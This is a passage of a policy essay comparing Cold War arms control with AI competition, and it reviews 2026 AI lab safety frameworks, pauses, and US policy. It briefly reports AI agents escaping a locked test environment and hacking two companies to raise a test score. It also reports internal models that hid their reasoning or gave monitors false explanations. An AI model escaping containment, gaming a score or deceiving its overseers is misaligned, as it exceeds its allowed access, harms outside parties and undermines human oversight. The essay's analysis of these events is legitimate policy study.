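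The date of the leak can be worked out from five victims who lived and worked outside the strip. They were reservists who had attended classes at an army base inside it, starting on the morning of Monday 2 April. Between then and the first illnesses on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, so the spores escaped that day.

Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They began with an official list of 68 dead, removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Other accounts put the toll at about 105 or even a thousand, but on much weaker evidence.

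The accident seems to have happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system, according to Kanatjan Alibekov, once a senior official in the Soviet programme, who spoke to PBS Frontline. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city, though this is one man's estimate. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the workers were careless because they were rushing to meet a deadline, so Sverdlovsk is poor evidence that competition makes people cut corners to save time. Rivalry did help to keep a large and dangerous programme going, and to make its managers hide the accident.

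Hiding the leak probably led to more deaths. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had escaped, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests they might have saved more people if they had known. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, by which time at least 14 of the victims listed by Meselson and colleagues had died. From the next day the city sent most suspected cases to one hospital with a special intensive care unit, and in mid-April it began offering vaccination to 59,000 people. A warning on 2 April could have started this response more than a week sooner, but would also have exposed a breach of the treaty.

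### The opposite mistake

Governments can also think a rival is further behind than it is. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. It tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had collected an estimated 10,000 pages on the Western work, including a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Ord says this intelligence may have saved one or two years. The Soviets also captured German uranium, which brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Britain and the United States had tried to keep uranium from the Soviets by gaining control of about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore.

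A reader of Belfield's essay objected that it drew its lessons from cases of overestimation and left out this one. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale for AI researchers and made no claim about whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is more common. That is fair, but it means the cases show only that able people with access to secret intelligence have raced against rivals who were not racing. It doesn't follow that a given warning about a rival is probably false, and a state that dismissed all such warnings would sometimes be wrong.

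Underestimating a rival matters most for plans that rely on a lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead in AI to work on safety, which requires knowing how long the lead is. American officials in the 1940s thought they had more than twice as much time as they did before the Soviets built an atomic bomb, and in the late 1950s their successors thought they were about to fall behind in missiles when they were pulling ahead. The American lead was also shorter for the fusion bomb. The United States tested one in 1952. The Soviets tested a device in 1953 that got most of its power from fission, and a true fusion bomb in 1955.

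Ord expects key ideas in AI to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A developer that relied on its lead and put off safety work until it was close to general intelligence might then have almost no time to do it. Ord therefore argues that researchers must work on safety and control while they develop the AI itself.

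## Agreements between nuclear rivals, and what had to come first

The governments that built nuclear weapons out of fear of one another also tried to limit them together. Their record helps answer whether rivals ever agreed on control before the weapons existed, and whether they had to trust each other before they could agree.

### Bohr's attempt to start early

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the Allied bomb project when he reached England. In 1944 he proposed to Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August that Britain and the United States approach the Soviet Union, then their ally, before the bomb was finished. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, which he later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

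Harari wants trust to come before the technology, whereas Bohr hoped that talks about the technology would produce trust. Bohr argued that a government could be sure of another's sincerity only once they discussed what each would give up to control the technology. He also thought the offer had to come early, and in a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a late one might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept. The late offer to China that Aschenbrenner proposes would face the same objection.

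Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about new technologies. They note that Bohr never explained how control would work, including how anyone would check compliance. Roosevelt worried more about Bohr himself. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, the president's science adviser Vannevar Bush recorded that Roosevelt wanted to know how much Bohr had been told and whether he was trusted. In September 1944 Roosevelt joined Churchill, whose distrust of Bohr is well known, in signing a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). It rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

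Nobody can know whether an early approach would have worked. It would have revealed less than the two leaders feared, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Bohr changed his emphasis after the war. By 1950 he thought the failure of talks at the United Nations had shown that progress needed "an atmosphere of greater confidence", and he proposed that countries open up to one another as a first step. This later view is closer to the trust-first version of the precondition claim.

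### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States did offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, to design a system of control. They first looked for a workable inspection system, but concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone could never work. Power plants and bombs need mostly the same materials and factories, so a country could do most of the work towards a bomb while obeying a ban. A single uranium-enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank. A state that expected others to cheat would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

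The Acheson–Lilienthal plan, named after the officials who oversaw it, proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national plant was for, because any such plant would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed. The plan was not based on trust between countries, but it would have required them to give up far more independence than any earlier arms agreement had.

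Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher. The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan of its own, put forward by the diplomat Andrei Gromyko. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the two sides were far apart on three points:

- **Who goes first.** Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Gromyko wanted every bomb destroyed within three months.
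- **Who can punish.** Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto in the Security Council over atomic matters. The Soviets insisted on keeping it, because America and its allies dominated the United Nations.
- **Who can look.** The United States wanted intrusive inspection. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and Gromyko's plan left each country to punish violators under its own laws.

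The veto was the most loudly disputed issue and probably the least important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by war, whatever the Security Council decided. The order of steps mattered more. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and the Americans asked to see both before deciding whether to play. This order would have let the United States learn the Soviet secrets and then abandon the agreement.

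The Soviet Union did soften its official position. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

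Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think the hardest cause to remove was the trade-off between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them where to bomb. American officials also felt little urgency, because most expected to keep their monopoly for many years.

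The failure is weaker evidence for the trust-first version than it first appears. Distrust was plainly part of the problem. But Stalin, if Gromyko was right, wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs as long as war with the Soviet Union was possible. These preferences are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a trust dilemma, and believing the other side's promises would not have changed them. Agreement was also harder because only one side had the bomb, so any order of steps would favour somebody. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal strength might have made a bargain easier to find.

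With no agreement, some people in the United States and Britain proposed a war to stop the Soviet Union from building the bomb. Several American generals favoured war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back because the public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, and officials thought they had plenty of time. They add that credible news of Soviet progress might have rallied support for an attack. Inspections that revealed a rival's progress without limiting it could therefore have made war more likely.

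### Agreements between armed enemies

Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union became possible only after both had the bomb. The two countries signed all the agreements below, and other countries also signed the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and the germ weapons ban.

| Agreement | Relations between the superpowers | How they checked compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Hostile, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | Little to check except that the line worked |
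| Partial test ban, August 1963 | Hostile, with a slight thaw | Each side's own instruments, outside the other's territory |
| Non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | Hostile, but both wanted fewer nuclear states | International inspectors in countries without the bomb |
| Germ weapons ban, April 1972 | Détente, a deliberate easing of tension | No inspections |
| Limits on missiles and missile defences, May 1972 | Détente, during the Vietnam War | Satellites |
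| Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Improving quickly | Inspectors on each other's soil |

The hotline required the least trust because a broken line would endanger both sides, so neither could gain by cheating. During the Cuban crisis of October 1962, official messages typically took six hours to arrive, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, and the United States needed nearly twelve to receive and decode Khrushchev's first settlement offer. The Soviets had proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, but Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* shows that both governments later put such ideas into sweeping plans for general disarmament, which made no progress. In December 1962 the United States suggested taking the measures one at a time, and six months later the two sides agreed on a telegraph line with a radio backup. Washington used it during the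 Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to keep Moscow from misreading the movements of American warships.

The test ban took eight years to negotiate. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, while the Soviets held that detectors outside their borders were enough (ADST, 2016). In June 1963 Khrushchev praised a conciliatory speech by Kennedy as the best by any American president since Roosevelt, yet he still refused inspections. A little goodwill was not enough to settle the dispute, so the negotiators narrowed the treaty. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes, and banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

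This solved the problem of trust, and fewer people breathed radioactive fallout, the danger that the Castle Bravo test had made famous. But both superpowers moved their testing underground, and they carried out most of their nuclear tests after the treaty. France and China did not sign, although Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says that they now abide by its terms.

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other limited each country to two sites for defence against missiles. A state that could shoot down the other's missiles might dare to strike first, so by leaving themselves open to retaliation, each gave the other less reason to fear a surprise attack.

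Much of this thinking came from a Harvard-MIT seminar around 1960. *Are you really in a race?* notes that many of the seminar's members later entered government and contributed to the 1972 negotiations. Scholars worked out the ideas during the missile-gap scare, about a decade before the two governments could use them.

The Moscow agreements did not depend on warm relations. Less than three weeks before the signing, Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. They also set up a standing commission where either could raise suspected violations. According to one critic, the AI Futures Project's Plan A lacks a comparable procedure for deciding what to do next.

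But satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries put several on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing under the freeze. A treaty that limits only what inspectors can count may shift the competition to areas they are unable to monitor. A cap on AI chips could likewise encourage states to put more effort into algorithms.

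The 1987 treaty went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated 2,692 by 1991. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories. Stalin had feared that inspectors would be spies, but the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a more open country and better relations with the West. Trust seems to have helped, though Gorbachev also badly needed to cut military spending.

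These agreements show that rivals don't always have to trust each other before they can agree. Hostile governments that suspected each other of cheating still accepted limits on the weapons they feared most, mainly by choosing limits that each could check for itself. But the early limits were modest. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000, and fell steeply only after relations improved. Better relations may not have been necessary for an agreement, but they seem to have helped rivals accept deep cuts and open their factories to inspectors.

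### Two treaties signed in the same spring

The 1972 ban on germ weapons can be compared unusually directly with the missile agreements, because the superpowers signed it less than seven weeks earlier, when the level of trust between them was about the same. The ban had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused might have a veto. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on a huge scale.

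The Soviets broke the missile-defence treaty too, but with a different result. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the station down.

The comparison suggests that verification works better than trust, although the two cases differed in other ways. Germ weapons are easier to hide, because a plant that makes them can pass for a vaccine factory, whereas a radar station is enormous and stands in the open. This helps to explain both why the germ-weapons treaty had no inspections and why the Soviets thought they could break it. Inspections might have missed the Soviet programme anyway, but without them the treaty relied only on good faith, and the Soviets broke it.

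The 1987 missile ban ended less clearly, and its history suggests that inspections can substitute for trust only while they continue. The inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

### How states without the technology joined

An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have achieved little if dozens of other countries had built bombs. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

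Under the non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Each country also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs. This exchange of technology for restraint resembles the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, but it covered far more than two countries.

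The agency was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, because it inspected national plants instead of owning them. Barnard and colleagues had predicted that such a system could not work. They were partly right, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it showed to inspectors, who learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agreed to them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. But most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Inspection, though imperfect, probably helped, as did American protection of allies such as Japan and West Germany. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement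 may be more feasible for AI than one powerful monopoly.

The nuclear powers' side of the bargain was vague, and many other governments think the nuclear powers have broken it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made developing countries a more concrete offer. They got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that covered the added cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and its donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol, which both did. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

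Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem, partly because no country could dominate others by making more refrigerant, and chemical companies were finding substitutes at a bearable cost. Countries asked to give up advanced AI would lose much more, so they would need far more compensation. This might include the use of powerful systems that others had built and tested, the kind of exchange promised in the non-proliferation treaty.

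### How much of the survival was luck?

People who reject the claim that cooperation must come first can point out that the superpowers built nuclear weapons with no prior agreement, and the world survived. They might say that if safety had strictly required cooperation first, the Cold War should have ended in disaster.

The warning systems of both sides produced dangerous false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The satellites had mistaken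 sunlight on high clouds for launches. Tension was extreme because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

These alarms do not prove that war was near. In both cases somebody checked the warning and rejected it, as the procedures were designed to ensure, and someone other than Petrov would have decided whether to launch. But there were only minutes to check, and in 1983 much depended on Petrov's judgement.

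The absence of nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the danger was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding it for the 77 years to 2026 would still be 46 percent. At 3 percent a year it would be about 10 percent, and at 0.1 percent a year about 93 percent. The absence of war makes the highest estimates of the risk unlikely, but it is hardly enough to distinguish a fairly safe world from one in which the odds of avoiding war were about even. It shows that cooperation did not strictly have to come first for nuclear war to be avoided, but not that doing without it was safe.

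The false alarms are also a reason not to put too much faith in agreements, since both happened after the hotline and the 1972 treaties. Those agreements had left thousands of missiles ready to launch, with flight times of about half an hour, so a mistaken warning could still have led to war. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers would share data from their warning systems, but it never opened.

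### Arms control at the end of 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired as scheduled in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

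President Putin offered to keep respecting New START's main limits while the two sides negotiated. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the offer and that his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that included China. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September there was still no replacement, and the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

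On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but they set out no steps towards arms limits. Trump said China was willing to stop building weapons only if the United States cut its own arsenal by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing". But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The meeting may lead to progress, but a similar dialogue among the five recognised nuclear powers has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

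Disputes over other matters have repeatedly stopped nuclear talks between rivals. Washington ended its talks with Moscow on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine, and China ended its talks with Washington after a single meeting in 2023 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1972, however, the superpowers kept their nuclear talks going despite the Vietnam War. Rivals can make agreements without trusting each other, but those agreements must be maintained, and governments may stop maintaining them when relations worsen. An AI treaty meant to last ten years would also have to survive periods of worsening relations.

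### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear weapon normally does nothing until someone decides to use it, so the superpowers could build first and negotiate later. They installed a hotline, for example, after learning from the Cuban missile crisis. If the main danger of advanced AI is a loss of control, the first serious accident could leave nobody able to negotiate. This difference makes the case for agreeing first stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. It matters less if the danger is war or misuse by people, or if smaller accidents give warning in time.

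Other differences make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons lose their value once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops helping. They also note that AI is already a major economic technology in private hands, while states owned early nuclear technology and few people depended on it. The talks of 1946 failed even though everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and the dangers of AI are subtler and more dependent on theory.

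Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to check. Barnard and colleagues could build their plan around uranium because it was physically impossible to start making a bomb without it, and they rightly expected that to remain true. MIRI's draft treaty gives chips a similar role, but no law of nature fixes how many chips an advanced AI needs. A secret training run also produces no seismic waves or fallout, so an AI test ban could not rely on instruments in other countries to detect violations.

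Some differences between 1946 and today make agreement on AI easier. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and that their interests conflicted less, although the second judgement is less true now. More importantly, fear of losing control of AI could give both governments a self-interested reason for restraint. Stalin and Truman had no such reason, because a working bomb threatened mainly the enemy.

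Technical experts may also be mistaken about how to control a new technology. The 1946 plan would have supplied countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel, which scientists at the time wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb. If the plan had been adopted, countries would have received bomb material labeled as safe fuel, and the authority would have had to notice the mistake and change the rules before a member exploited it.

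## Whether rivalry is making AI companies and governments less careful today

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they promise to use if a model has them. Some frameworks now let a company use weaker safeguards if its competitors do. These clauses are more direct evidence about the race than any game-theory model or historical comparison, because the companies that wrote them also explained why they added them.

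### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then already be at greater risk, and that its own safeguards could do less about it. It could make the change only if it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

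These conditions rule out a sudden collapse in standards, but standards might still fall gradually. If a rival cut its safeguards in ten small steps, OpenAI could follow just behind, and each step might look too small to matter.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser version. It warns that some safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, it may consider what is already available elsewhere. If equally capable models have few safeguards, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

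For misuse, this reasoning is fairly sound. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk. The reasoning fails for loss of control. If two companies each run a system with an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75 percent, almost double the risk from one company. Google DeepMind's test for releasing models that can automate AI research accordingly leaves out what rivals' models can do, although the company may still match its rivals' security against theft. OpenAI's clause applies to every danger the company tracks, including AI that improves itself, even though a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to be less careful about that danger.

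Both clauses apply to any competitor, American or Chinese, so they are mainly evidence about rivalry between companies. They show that the companies expect pressure, but not that they have given in to it. The Decoder mentions reports from around the time of OpenAI's update that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That would be an actual loss of care, as the race models predict. But OpenAI was also moving to automated tests because it was releasing models more often, so some of the time may have been saved without reducing safety.

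### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, went further than its rivals' later ones. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

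Anthropic's main reason is the argument for racing, applied to companies. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

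This is the clearest case so far of competition changing a safety decision, but the decision concerned a promise about the future. Anthropic weakened that promise because it expected rivals to be careless, before any rival had forced it to. It acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Laboratory trials that might show the risk is high take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
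- **Little help from government.** Washington has put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, so no federal rule makes rivals take the same precautions.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND's highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from security agencies.

Rivalry contributes to each of these difficulties. Biological risks would be hard to test for even without competitors, though the trials would go out of date more slowly. Rivalry with China explains a good deal of the US government's priorities. The security standard is so demanding because foreign states may try to steal the models. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers bound by a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models, so an agreement would make safety easier to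 achieve as well as slow the race.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers and engineers or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
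| All competitors at this level can show strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A close race with a careless competitor | None, though it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases it has not covered |

The promise for a company that is ahead closely resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work. Neither applies in a close race, when the models of racing predict the most danger. A company that keeps the promise to match careful competitors behaves like a player in a trust dilemma, holding back if it has good evidence that the others are doing so.

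Competition has also spread some precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic put stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons into use in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. So companies seem willing to copy precautions while the burden is small. Anthropic has retreated from the more demanding precautions, which it thinks more powerful models will need.

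Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the companies created this problem themselves. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argues that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would at least have solved the problem between American companies by binding them all at once.

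### OpenAI slows down alone

Events that summer tested the idea that no company can slow down by itself without falling behind. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities. The company's framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

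OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from stricter security, so safety did slow the developer down, as the race models assume.

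Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) covers both decisions. A company that expected to gain by racing no matter what its rivals did would not have paused first, so OpenAI must have thought that the danger was large or that a two-week pause would do it little harm.

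But the pause was short. On 1 September, 25 days after its finding about Astra, OpenAI said that it would soon release the model widely and keep only the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes, and had to look safe as well as fast-growing. OpenAI also had to account for an embarrassing break-in. The episode shows that a company can pause briefly without an agreement, especially after an accident, but it is little evidence of whether one would pause for six months, the time Aschenbrenner imagines a country with a long lead could spare.

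### What employees say

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)). The statement eventually received 1,386 signatures. Senior executives were among the signers, who asked for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary (Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)) but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

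The signers asked for an international effort, which suggests they think American law alone could not solve the problem. But the statement cannot show how common this view is, because only people who agreed had reason to sign. On the first day's list, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

Other insiders blame commerce more. One AI researcher said publicly in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that concern rises with seniority (Fortune (2026)). Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune (2026)).

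More than two dozen sources told Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

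Both companies answered that they were willing to slow down. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". The sources are anonymous, and their fear about what executives will do is not evidence that executives have done it. At the time of the report, the companies had kept these models from the public.

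Keeping a model private is only partial restraint. Anthropic itself has said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August the company disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and producing data (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). A company can use such a model to build the next one without outsiders seeing. This secrecy is a problem for mutual restraint, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if they learn of each other's progress quickly.

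Employees' complaints are mostly about profit and competition with other AI companies. They are good evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, but weak evidence that rivalry with China causes it.

### The China argument in Washington

Rivalry between nations is easier to see in the arguments politicians and companies make about regulation. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used that fear. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just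 being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

The argument was central to policy by 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who recalled that officials privately calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, leading members of both parties said America had to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Altman asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

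It is harder to show that the argument changed a decision. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's adviser David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can hardly have been the original reason.

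California is another unclear case. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest models. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Sponsors of such laws were still raising concerns about these risks in September 2026, when they called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Fear of China has made regulation harder to pass in America but has not prevented it.

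The federal government also became more cautious in 2026, while still promising to win the AI race. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

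The US government held back Anthropic's models for 19 days without any matching step by China, which is evidence against the view that a government in a race will never restrain its own leading companies. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so fear of rivals may have motivated the withdrawal as much as fear of accidents. Rivalry can make a government more careful about theft and foreign misuse but less willing to regulate how companies train their models. The process was also unpredictable, and investors and executives, including some who welcomed regulation, complained to Axios about ad hoc decisions (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

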